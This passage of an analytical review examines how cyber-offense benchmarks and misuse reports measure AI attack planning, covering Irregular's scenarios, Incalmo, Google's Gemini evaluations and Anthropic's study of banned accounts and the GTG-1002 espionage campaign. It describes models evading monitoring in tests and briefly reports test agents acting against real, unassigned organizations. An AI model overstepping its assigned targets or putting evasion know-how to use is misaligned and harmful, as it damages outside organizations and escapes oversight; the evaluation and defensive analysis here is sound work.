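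The benchmark has three levels. A task tests one skill, a path follows one branch of the tree through several steps, and a campaign offers several routes with obstacles and uncertainty. At the campaign level, a model has to work out which passwords open which machines, whether to move on or keep exploring where it is, and how to avoid alerting monitoring tools that react to its actions. Some scenarios include simulated employees with different levels of caution. The model may have to keep its story consistent over several exchanges with them, which is closer to dealing with a real organization than scanning a server is.

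Irregular calls the ability to coordinate all this "orchestration", but it has not published any scores for it. Its design records wrong choices at a branch, dead-end plans, and attempts at steps that are impossible in the network's current state. It also measures how far a model's decisions differ from the best ones. These measures would cover ordering steps and changing plans better than any flag count does.

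The published results are less detailed. Irregular's undated post *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* stated that no tested model had solved any of the company's scenarios. When Irregular later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28 percent. On separate, single-objective tasks, it averaged 98 percent for network attacks and 91 percent for vulnerability research. Irregular concludes that the model has clear limitations in orchestration and operational security, and that it does worse when it must stay consistent for a long time or make quick decisions.

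That conclusion may be right, but the gap between 28 percent and more than 90 percent does not prove it. Even with a perfect plan, a model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time would finish twelve independent steps only 28 percent of the time. Irregular would need to publish how often each kind of failure occurred to separate poor planning from ordinary failures that add up over many steps. It acknowledges that its measurement of how errors build up over long tasks is still coarse.

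### Separating planning from execution

Another way to isolate planning is to let the model decide what to do and have ordinary software carry it out. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University with a co-author from Anthropic, describes such a system. It also expands MHBench, the benchmark that Missotten and colleagues audited, from 10 simulated networks to 40, with 22 to 50 machines each. The goal is to copy important data in 10 of the networks and to take control of important machines in the other 30.

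The researchers first gave existing systems ten of the networks, and almost all of the systems failed. The best one combined a model with a command line and an expert's instructions. To see why it failed, they compared its logs with solutions they had written. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90 percent of its commands were irrelevant to every step the attack needed, such as attempts to guess passwords for a service that wasn't a way in. Another 6 to 41 percent were attempts at a useful step that the model got wrong. By this count, the model chose irrelevant actions more often than it made mistakes carrying out useful ones.

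In Incalmo, the language model chooses among five kinds of task: scanning, finding information, moving to another machine, gaining higher permissions and copying data out. Software without a language model then carries out the task. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo achieved at least part of its goal in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the best earlier system using the same model. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

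Incalmo helps with planning as well as execution, so this result doesn't prove that Sonnet 4 could already plan attacks on its own. The short menu rules out most irrelevant actions, one component keeps track of what the model has learned about the network, and another suggests possible routes to a machine. The planning left to the model was probably easy, since Singer and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference and that even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most networks.

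The system requires some real decisions. In a network modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, Sonnet 4 took over a web server, found nothing there that helped it go further, and turned to a second server, where it found the passwords it needed. It had to switch servers to succeed, but the score doesn't record the switch. None of the networks has defenders, so the planner never has to weigh speed against the risk of discovery.

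MITRE researchers have also tested models in simulated offensive operations. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for these evaluations, with three benchmarks and simulations of realistic threats. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah, 2025) describes the framework as a replacement for all-or-nothing tests such as CTF tasks. Singer and colleagues describe one OCCULT evaluation as a preliminary case study in which a model-based system attacks a private network of several machines. This kind of test requires a model to order its steps and respond to what it finds, but not to choose which organization to attack. When Singer and colleagues tried a similar approach on their own networks, it didn't achieve even partial success in any of them.

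### Which parts the tests score

| Part of planning | CTFExplorer | CyScenarioBench | Incalmo on MHBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among targets | Mostly supplied by the queue | Organization supplied; choice of machines exercised | Organization supplied; choice of machines exercised |
| Ordering steps | Exercised within a service | Scored in the design | Exercised, with suggested routes |
| Allocating effort | Scored in part, under fixed limits | Exercised | Exercised |
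| Staying undetected | Absent | Exercised; monitoring tools react | Absent |
| Changing course | Exercised, with prompting | Scored in the design | Exercised |
| Stopping | Partly supplied by a rule | No separate measure | Exercised; the model can declare itself finished |

None of the three scores the choice of which organization to attack. A test of that choice would need several mock organizations that differ in value and difficulty, and it would have to score the choice separately from the outcome. Suppose breaking into company A earns 100 points, breaking into company B earns 30, and the model has time to try only one. If it has a 10 percent chance of success against A and a 60 percent chance against B, the expected scores are 10 and 18. Choosing A is the worse decision, even if the model gets lucky and earns 100 points.

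To find those probabilities, testers could have the same model attack each company many times and count the successes, but this would multiply the cost of an already expensive kind of test. The right answer would also differ between models, since a stronger one might do better to attack A, so the test would partly measure whether a model can judge its own ability. The points depend on the attacker's goal, and a spy and a criminal would assign them differently. Testers can score whether a target serves a given goal, but there is no correct answer for scoring the choice of goal.

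### Attacks on targets nobody assigned

Some evidence on target choice comes from incidents rather than scored tasks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which AI agents under test acted against real organizations that nobody had assigned as targets. Giving an agent a target therefore doesn't necessarily limit it to that target.

These incidents are weak evidence that an agent can choose targets well. An agent might act against an outside organization because it expects to gain something useful for its task, or because a badly configured test leads it to treat the organization as part of the exercise. It meaningfully chooses a target only in the first case. Even then, it is pursuing the testers' goal, and nothing shows that it compared possible victims and picked the most promising. Incident reports also provide little evidence of how often agents with the same opportunity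 stayed within their limits.

Testers could learn more by recording every action an agent takes outside its assigned target, along with the reasons it gives. Counting these actions would measure how often the agent oversteps its instructions, but not how well it plans. The reasons would be more useful for judging how the agent chooses targets, if they showed which alternatives it had considered.

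## Google's record of misuse attempts and the benchmark built on it

Google has a large record of what real attackers have tried to do with AI. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues used it to choose tasks for a benchmark. They wrote mainly for defenders. A company can't tell from a model's high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle whether to change its software, its plans for responding to an attack, or nothing.

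### The 12,000 attempts

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The paper describes one main source for this record, the use of Google's Gemini models by known "advanced persistent threat" groups from more than 20 countries. These groups are well resourced and usually work for a state.

The paper doesn't define an instance, which could be one question to the model or a long series of them. All the instances are attempts, so they don't show whether the model's answers helped. If all 12,000 come from the Gemini data, they leave out groups that Google hasn't identified and attackers who used another company's model.

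Rodriguez and colleagues publish examples for each stage of the kill chain, with delivery and exploitation combined. The table paraphrases some of these examples and shows how many the paper lists.

| Kill-chain stage | What attackers tried to use AI for | Examples listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studying published flaws; researching defense organizations; understanding a public database of a target's staff | 7 |
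| Weaponization | Adding encryption to malware; writing scripts; inventing company profiles | 4 |
| Delivery and exploitation | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive; researching ways into email accounts and routers | 7 |
| Installation | Making an email add-in look legitimate and installing it unnoticed | 4 |
| Command and control | Reading a machine's logs remotely; managing a company's user directory | 5 |
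| Actions on objectives | Finding sensitive documents; copying data out of hijacked email accounts | 3 |

The paper doesn't state how many of the 12,000 instances fall in each phase. A chart shows how common different techniques were within reconnaissance, but not how common reconnaissance was compared with other phases. Readers therefore can't calculate each phase's share of misuse and compare it with that phase's share of a benchmark. They can't estimate these shares from the paper's 30 examples either, because the researchers selected them from thousands and don't claim that they are proportionate.

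The labels are also imprecise. Reverse engineering software that detects intruders appears under both reconnaissance and exploitation. Of the seven reconnaissance examples, only two are clearly about an organization or its people, and a third is about a target's infrastructure. The other four concern software flaws or security products in general. ATT&CK would place some of that work under resource development, which includes acquiring information about flaws.

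### From attack types to a cost score

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI is that it could make expensive parts of an attack cheap. Their method for measuring this has four stages:

1. Choose a set of typical attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each, meaning the phases that cost attackers the most or hold them back.
3. Build tests of whether a model can do the work in those phases.
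4. Run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which estimates how much the model lowers the cost of attacks.

The researchers compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. To choose the attacks, they consulted experts and drew on the Gemini data, a think tank's list of major incidents, breach data from Google's security firm Mandiant, and public reports by other security companies. They selected attack types that are common, that do serious harm and that AI seems likely to help with. The last criterion makes the method partly circular. If AI turned out to help with a type of attack that nobody expected, the set might not include it.

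The paper refers to seven attack archetypes, but its list, its table of past incidents and its heatmap all contain the same six:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which makes a system unavailable
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication
- SQL injection, which exploits flaws in how a website handles database queries
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

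These categories overlap. Phishing is a way to gain access, malware is a tool, and denial of service is a result, so one operation can belong to several categories. That would make a combined score hard to calculate, because an attack in two categories could count twice. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest weighting attacks by how common or important they are, much as an inflation index weights items by how much people spend on them, but they publish no weights.

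For the second stage, they propose estimating four kinds of cost for each phase of an attack: time, labor, specialist knowledge, and the difficulty of repeating the work against many targets. They then propose judging how far AI could reduce these costs. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar exercise on more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of every kill-chain stage, and Google estimated how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate.

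How much time a model saves in an attack depends partly on how long each phase takes without it. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, of which exploitation takes 60, writing malware 20 and everything else 20. A model that halves the time for malware shortens the attack by 10 percent, while a model that halves the time for exploitation shortens it by 30 percent. The two models might still have the same solve rate on their respective tasks.

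The third stage calls for several measurements, including how long a task takes a person with and without AI, how much skill the user needs, and whether the model can repeat the task on many targets. The published results contain only success rates, with no numerical cost differential score. The paper instead uses a heatmap to rate the potential for cost reduction in each phase of the six attack types, but it gives no formula for deriving those ratings from success rates. The method for measuring costs therefore remains a proposal, and the results can't show how much Gemini reduces the cost of an attack.

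### The fifty tasks

Outside organizations helped Rodriguez and colleagues write 50 new tasks, which models couldn't have seen in training. There are three types. In vulnerability tasks, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in a single service, machine or application. The designers kept these narrow so that a model couldn't succeed in some other way, such as by stealing a password. In evasion tasks, the model has to do something on a machine without setting off the monitoring software. Network simulations involve several machines and require the model to plan and adapt.

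The paper lists 32 of the tasks by kill-chain stage and describes the other 18 as variants of them. The coverage shares below are calculated from that list and are not in the paper.

| Kill-chain stage | Tasks listed | Coverage share (%) | What the tasks involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 5 | 15.6 | Scanning, exploring a network, finding credentials |
| Weaponization | 4 | 12.5 | Exploiting flaws, using valid accounts |
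| Delivery | 4 | 12.5 | Attacks through websites, intercepting traffic, gaining permissions |
| Exploitation | 8 | 25.0 | Flaws in encryption, memory handling and web applications |
| Installation | 3 | 9.4 | Remote services and central company servers |
| Command and control | 4 | 12.5 | Hiding or relaying communication |
| Actions on objectives | 4 | 12.5 | Copying data out |

Every stage has at least three tasks, but judging by their names, five tasks outside the exploitation row also involve exploiting a flaw: two under weaponization, two under delivery and one under installation. Counting these raises exploitation's share from 8 of the 32 tasks to 13, or about 41 percent.

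The misuse examples and the benchmark tasks differ most in the early phases. The misuse examples under weaponization include attackers inventing company profiles and planning publicity, whereas the benchmark's tasks for that phase include exploiting an internet-facing application. No listed task involves renting a server, opening an account or creating a persona. None involves phishing, although phishing is the first archetype and the misuse examples include fraudulent business emails.

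The benchmark's coverage of reconnaissance is less clear. Attackers used AI to research defense organizations and their staff, while the listed tasks are mainly technical. But according to the paper's results section, the reconnaissance tasks included gathering open-source intelligence. One of the five tasks, "web exploration", could refer to this or to exploring a single website. The model's only tool was a command line, so any open-source research probably happened in a prepared environment.

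The table also has no row for evasion, because the kill chain has no stage for it. Even if a third of the benchmark tested avoiding detection, a count by kill-chain stage would not show it.

### What Gemini 2.0 could do

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, an older model whose results are of historical interest. Each task ended with a flag, and the model could run up to 30 commands per attempt. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16 percent. The paper also gives the share of tasks solved for four skills. The fractions in the last column are inferred.

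| Skill | Tasks solved (%) | Fraction that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection) | 40 | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30 | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11 | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25 | 1 of 16 |

These fractions add up to 11 solved tasks out of 50. If each task belongs to exactly one skill, the only other fractions that fit the percentages and the total are 2 of 5 for operational security and 6 of 20 for malware development, with the other two skills unchanged. In both cases, the model solved only one reconnaissance task, probably an easy one called "network reconnaissance", which it solved in 40 percent of its attempts. Solving one more would have doubled the reconnaissance rate to 22 percent.

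The paper reports that the model solved 12 tasks: both of the trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. But its list of solved tasks contains four easy, four medium and one hard, which makes 11 with the two trivial ones. It also states that the model solved half of the easy tasks, which matches the four in the list. Eleven therefore seems more likely. The difference hardly changes the overall result, but it affects whether the model solved any hard task.

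The 40 percent for operational security was the highest rate of the four. Rodriguez and colleagues say this is because most of these tasks don't require a long series of commands without mistakes. Gemini often failed longer tasks because it invented a tool option or got the command slightly wrong. It also relied on generic strategies and sometimes kept trying small variations of the same one.

Six of the nine non-trivial tasks listed as successes are evasion tasks, all versions of two actions: searching a large file system and encrypting one. The model did well only when it knew how a simple detection method worked, succeeding in 44 and 50 percent of attempts. Without that knowledge, it succeeded in 5 and 10 percent. Against a real monitoring product, it succeeded in 10 percent of attempts with or without the knowledge. A real attacker would have to find out what the target uses to detect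 intruders, so the testers had in effect done part of the reconnaissance in the tasks where the model did best.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack or give significant help with a high-impact one. They judged from both the misuse data and the test results that AI was making attackers faster and more productive but had not changed what attackers could do.

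### The claim that other tests overlook evasion

Rodriguez and colleagues claim that other evaluations concentrate on exploiting flaws and developing new exploits, and often overlook evasion, detection avoidance, obfuscation and persistence, areas where AI could help attackers substantially. They say earlier work had "not strictly overlooked" exploring a network, exploiting flaws across several machines and directing long attacks, but they consider these abilities important to measure too.

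Reconnaissance therefore belongs to the second group only in the sense of exploring a network. The paper doesn't claim that benchmarks neglect research on organizations and people, resource development or the choice of targets. Its misuse examples support testing some of these, but the paper doesn't argue for doing so.

The paper supports its claim by describing earlier tests rather than counting how many of their tasks cover each phase. It notes, for instance, that CTF tasks usually give a model one machine, while a real attacker may face hundreds or thousands and has to decide which matter. Missotten and colleagues sorted the tasks in six other benchmarks by phase, and their audit partly supports the claim. Persistence and defense evasion are both absent from three of the six, but resource development is rarer than either.

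The evidence that AI is especially helpful in the overlooked areas is weaker. Rodriguez and colleagues cite the high solve rate for operational security, which depended heavily on short tasks and on telling the model how detection worked. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a summary for a wider audience, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) say AI can be particularly effective at evasion and persistence. But searching or encrypting files unnoticed doesn't show that a model can maintain access to a system, and the paper reports no separate result for persistence.

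### Later Gemini models

Google has continued to use a benchmark of 50 tasks, 12 of them hard, in its safety reports. The tasks are almost certainly the same as those in the 2025 paper, since the numbers match and Google cites the paper as the benchmark's motivation. The four skills now have different names: reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Google defines reconnaissance as finding and researching information and applying it to cybersecurity, which is broad enough to include research on people.

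Gemini models improved quickly on the 12 hard tasks. Gemini 2.0 had solved at most one, Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 by November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but experts who read the logs thought it could probably have solved both the intended way.

Part of the improvement since Gemini 2.0 may come from changes in the test. Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and run programs as well as commands, and its supporting software prompted it to think about and adjust its plans. Google gave it between 10 and 200 attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts has an 18 percent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 98 percent chance in 200. The number of solved tasks therefore reflects what a model can do at its best rather than how reliable it is.

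Google expected the first set to become too easy, so it commissioned 13 new tasks that simulate whole attacks. In one sequence it describes, the attacker does reconnaissance, exploits a flaw, explores the network and exploits a second flaw. Google says the new set covers all seven attack chains from the 2025 paper. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 tasks.

The 11 hard tasks that Gemini 3 Pro solved put it over Google's "alert threshold", a warning that a model may soon reach a critical capability level. To reach that level, a model must help attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached it, citing the 13 unsolved tasks as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro also crossed the alert threshold, according to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*,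 an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms.

The 13 failures are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't complete attacks like these alone, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a person. Someone who can connect the phases might need a model only for the individual tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro could solve nearly all of the hard ones. Besides the score, Google also considers expert reviews of the results and outside tests, in which hard tasks also remained difficult for the model. But an uplift study, in which people attempt the new tasks with and without Gemini, would measure its help more directly.

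The later results also contain less information about phases. The 2025 paper gave a solve rate for each skill and a chart by kill-chain stage, whereas the Gemini 3 Pro report groups its results by difficulty. A reader can't tell how many of the 12 hard tasks involve reconnaissance, or in which phase the model got stuck in the 13 longer ones. Reporting how far the model got in each simulated attack, as AISI does for its ranges, would show where it got stuck.

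### Google's later reports on misuse

Google's threat-intelligence reports have become more detailed since Rodriguez and colleagues did their analysis, and now describe resource development as well as research on targets. The January 2025 report, which the paper drew on, had already found that state-backed groups used Gemini to research infrastructure and free hosting providers.

In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had shifted from using AI to work faster to putting it inside malware, some of which changed its behavior while running. In a summary of the findings, Google (2025) called the new uses experiments and said state-backed groups were still trying to use AI for everything from reconnaissance to data exfiltration.

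The next report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026, found that AI had made attackers more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people) and malware development. State-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had come to rely on language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, described how attackers had used Gemini to profile valuable targets, identify an organization's main decision-makers and map its hierarchy, which had previously taken manual work.

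The table compares several uses from @IT's account with the tasks listed in the 2025 paper. The tactics and comparisons are inferences and do not come from Google.

| Reported use of AI | ATT&CK tactic | Closest tasks in the 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling people and mapping an organization | Reconnaissance | Open-source research, mentioned but not described |
| Building a fake cryptocurrency exchange to steal passwords | Resource development | None listed |
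| Writing and debugging malware | Resource development | Malware development |
| Setting up servers to control compromised machines | Resource development | Communication with such servers, but not setting them up |
| Holding natural conversations with a target to gain trust before sending malware | Initial access | None listed |
| Planning tests for flaws while posing as a security expert | Reconnaissance or resource development | Vulnerability tasks |

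Three of the six uses involve researching or deceiving people outside the attack group, and the benchmark covers these least well. The fake exchange shows how the phases depend on each other. A test could score whether the site works and looks convincing, but an attacker also needs somewhere to host it and a way to bring victims to it.

These cases show that attackers use AI for this work, but not how often they do so or how much it helps. Google found no breakthrough in propaganda campaigns, where groups used Gemini for research, writing and translation. One of the new malware programs uses Gemini to write part of its code while it runs, but Google regards the program as a small group's proof of concept.

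The May 2026 findings support more testing of exploitation. Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI, the first such case it had found. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented this. The case suggests that evaluations were right to give exploitation much of their attention, which Rodriguez and colleagues had criticized. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a move towards using AI on an industrial scale. It draws on activity on Gemini and on Mandiant's investigations of breaches, which can reveal attacks that used other companies' models.

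In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, an article on Google's September 2026 report, Townsend (2026) wrote that both criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. By November, attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous AI agents, according to that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* from Google.

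This shift makes Google's 13 end-to-end tasks more relevant than they were when attackers mostly asked a chatbot for help, because a system that runs an attack by itself has to complete the phases in sequence, as the tasks require. An attacker who asks Gemini to map a company's hierarchy still decides what to do with the answer, so testers would need an uplift study to measure how much the model helps.

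## Anthropic's record of banned accounts and other misuse reports

Google's published data doesn't break down the 12,000 misuse attempts by phase. Anthropic has released figures for some phases. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models between March 2025 and March 2026.

### How Anthropic chose and labeled the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and banned them for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It banned others during the year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to identify ATT&CK techniques. This probably favors long projects over short requests, because someone who spent weeks building malware with Claude left more activity to label than someone who asked a few questions about a company's managers, which may also have looked harmless.

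Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. Techniques missing from the summary therefore have no label. The post doesn't mention a second person or model labeling the same accounts as a check.

The result was 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. About 99 percent come from the Enterprise catalogue and the rest from ATT&CK's catalogue for mobile devices. Accounts average 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. An observation therefore seems to mean that one account used one technique, however often it did so. An account that asked for help with malware once would count the same as one that asked every day for months.

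### What attackers used Claude for

Guru and colleagues report two kinds of percentage. One is the share of accounts, which is the percentage of the 832 accounts that used AI for a given activity at least once. These shares add up to far more than 100% because most accounts used AI for many activities. The table gives the main shares.

| Activity | Place in ATT&CK | Share of accounts (%) |
|---|---|---|
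| Defense evasion | A tactic | 84.4 |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | A technique in resource development | 69.0 |
| Disguising files or code | A technique in defense evasion | 64.7 |
| Collecting data from a local system | A technique in collection | 55.9 |
| Impairing defenses | A technique in defense evasion | 54.9 |
| Injecting code into legitimate programs | A technique in defense evasion | 30.3 |
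| Lateral movement | A tactic | 6.5 |

A phase's share of observations is its percentage of all 13,873 labels, calculated like a benchmark's coverage share. By this measure, lateral movement makes up 0.7 percent, privilege escalation 2.4 percent, and exfiltration and impact 2.8 percent each. The 0.7 percent for lateral movement represents about 97 observations from the 54 accounts that used AI for it.

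The study's written findings give no percentage for reconnaissance or for resource development as a whole. Neither does the discussion of AI in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which analyzes most of the same data. At least 69 percent of accounts used Claude for resource development, since that share used it to develop capabilities, which is one of the techniques in that tactic. For reconnaissance, the written findings establish only that some accounts used Claude for it.

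The 69 percent is also mainly evidence about malware, since 560 of the 574 accounts that developed capabilities wrote it. Some accounts built scripts that manage online accounts automatically or keep websites from recognizing a browser, which could help someone run false identities. But the figure doesn't show how many attackers wanted help renting servers or creating personas, the parts of resource development that benchmarks hardly test.

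A label also doesn't show when in an attack someone used the AI. According to Verizon, Anthropic's labels cover both writing code for a technique and having the model carry it out. If someone asks Claude for a program that avoids antivirus software and copies files, the account can get labels for defense evasion and collection before any attack has begun. Much of the 84.4 percent for defense evasion may therefore be preparation.

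This could also explain why more than half of the accounts have a label for collecting data from a local system and so few have one for lateral movement. A data-stealing program takes data from the machine it infects and doesn't need to reach another. Guru and colleagues describe the collection label as harvesting data from compromised systems, while Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, take it to mean collecting data from the attacker's own systems. Neither description fits an account used only to write the program.

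Bans may also distort the profile. If Anthropic bans an account while its owner is still writing malware, the owner can't use that account for later phases. The low figures for work inside a network could partly reflect these early bans.

### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score. The score is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Maximum points | What raises the score |
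|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, signs from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's ability to help with the requested harm, and access through a programming interface or coding agent |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the AI model's potential to enable harm and has nothing to do with flaws in a victim's software.

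Security risk formulas often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to catch cases where one part is missing or unclear. Suppose an account that built working malware gets 25 points for threat and 25 for vulnerability, but none for impact because Anthropic knows of no victim. Multiplying would give zero, while adding gives 50, which is above the study's average of 46.8. Guru and colleagues accept that an account can score fairly high without any known harm, and they state that the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

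Claude itself grades the technical skill of each account's user, based on the prompts and tools used. To check how much this grade matters, the researchers removed it and ranked the accounts again. The two rankings were very similar (a Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order), and the top six accounts stayed in the same places. This suggests that the ranking depends little on Claude's grade, but the check doesn't test the other components, which include the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers and its investigators' judgment.

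Skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques an account used correlated at 0.27 with the score. Either one alone would account for less than 8 percent of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, adds that the least-skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Using many techniques is therefore a poor sign of expertise. It might have been a better sign before AI, when people had to learn each technique or buy a tool for it.

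Accounts limited to one kind of access had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, whichever kind they used, even though the score gives extra points for using a programming interface or coding agent. Either the extra points are few, or accounts that used only the chat interface gained more points on other parts of the score. About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so the comparison may also include only a small number of chat-only accounts.

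### Lateral movement and high scores

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, almost 10 points above the overall average. According to Guru and colleagues, no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well. They interpret this as a difference between preparing an attack and acting inside a live network. Defense evasion and resource development were about equally common among the highest- and lowest-scoring accounts.

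The interpretation is plausible, but the way the score is calculated makes the result likely. An attacker who moves from one machine to another is already inside a network, which usually means there is a victim. That should raise the points for impact, and it tends to make malicious intent clearer than a request for code does. The study therefore doesn't provide independent evidence that AI help with lateral movement leads to more damage. To test that, Anthropic would have to compare the accounts with what happened to their victims.

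Some of the more detailed results are based on few accounts. Remote services, a technique for moving between machines with ordinary administrator tools, was one of the techniques that were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. But fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used AI for it, so labeling one or two accounts differently could noticeably change the ratio.

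### Changes between the two half-years

Guru and colleagues compared the first six months with the second:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Account discovery (finding out which accounts exist) | Up 8.9% |
| Automated exfiltration | Up 6.2% |
| Phishing | Down 8.6% |
| Developing capabilities | Down 12% |
| Accounts at medium risk or above | From 33% to 56% of accounts |

The post describes the first four as changes in how often each technique occurred, but doesn't give the counts for either half. It isn't clear whether they are relative changes or percentage points, or whether they are adjusted for different numbers of accounts in the two halves. If 70 percent of accounts developed capabilities at first, a relative fall of 12 percent would leave about 62 percent and a fall of 12 points would leave 58 percent, which is still most accounts in either case.

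Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and note that the most common techniques hardly changed. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. In its shorter summary, Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from the same figures, saying that attackers are increasingly using AI deeper in the attack. The rise in account discovery supports this, since attackers normally use that technique after breaking in. A clear rise in lateral movement would strengthen the evidence, but the post gives no half-year figures for it.

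The rise in risk is much larger than any of the changes in technique. Guru and colleagues attribute it mainly to growth in harmful activities such as lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and installing backdoors on web servers. Lateral movement can't explain most of the rise. Only 54 accounts used AI for it in the whole year, but about 94 more accounts reached medium risk or above in the second half than in the first, assuming both halves had the same number of accounts.

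Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators learned to recognize more of what an account was doing, similar behavior would have received a higher score later in the year. The cut-off between low and medium risk could also matter, because if many accounts sit just below it, a small increase in points can move them across.

Verizon's figures suggest that nearly all of the increase from 33 to 56 percent came from accounts moving from low to medium risk. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 accounts from the first 11 months, and less than 1 percent of them (fewer than eight) were at high or critical risk. This inference assumes that Anthropic scored the larger set in the same way. Verizon describes the rating a little differently, mentioning the number of times an account triggered detection, so the scoring may have changed between the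 two publications.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. The group compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The case was the highest-risk one Anthropic had seen by June 2026 and scored 100 out of 100, which requires full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact.

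The group ran Claude Code on a computer with security-testing software and connected it to open-source tools so the model could run commands and see the results. A person supplied the strategic direction. The table shows the division of work as Guru and colleagues describe it, arranged here by ATT&CK tactic.

| Phase | What happened | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanning and mapping dozens of internet-facing services | AI |
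| Initial access | Exploiting a flaw in a public web server to reach the internal cloud network | AI, within the group's setup |
| Discovery | Finding administrator pages, databases and other internal systems | AI |
| Credential access | Collecting keys and access tokens | AI, within the group's setup |
| Lateral movement | Using those credentials to reach other parts of the network | AI, within the group's setup |
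| Collection | Gathering and compressing tens of thousands of internal records and documents | AI |
| Exfiltration | Downloading the data to the attacker's machine | A person, using tools connected to the AI |

The model also changed its approach when it encountered unexpected systems. Guru and colleagues infer from the last step that the operator kept control of the most consequential decisions. The only reconnaissance they describe is technical scanning.

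GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The number of techniques doesn't show whether they were part of a connected attack, like GTG-1002's, or came from requests for 30 unrelated scripts. Anthropic's proposed ATT&CK categories are meant to capture that difference.

MITRE's catalogue entry for the operation, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, records that the attackers used Claude Code to search database tables for user accounts and pick out those with high privileges. The entry labels this account discovery, the same label a human intruder doing the work by hand would get. It mentions the AI only in the accompanying comment, so a count of techniques would not show that AI was used.

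Security companies disagree about how new the campaign was. Verizon calls Anthropic's report on it a watershed for understanding what AI can do for attackers. Splunk is more skeptical, and its *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies* compares the model to a junior operator in an automated system that the attackers already had. On this view, much of the achievement came from the surrounding software, which automated reconnaissance, sorting, summarizing and basic exploitation. Guru and colleagues partly agree, since they expect the software that attackers build around a model to become the best way to distinguish dangerous users from others. Nobody has published a comparison of the same system with and without Claude, which would show how much the model added.

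### What Verizon learned by comparing accounts with breaches

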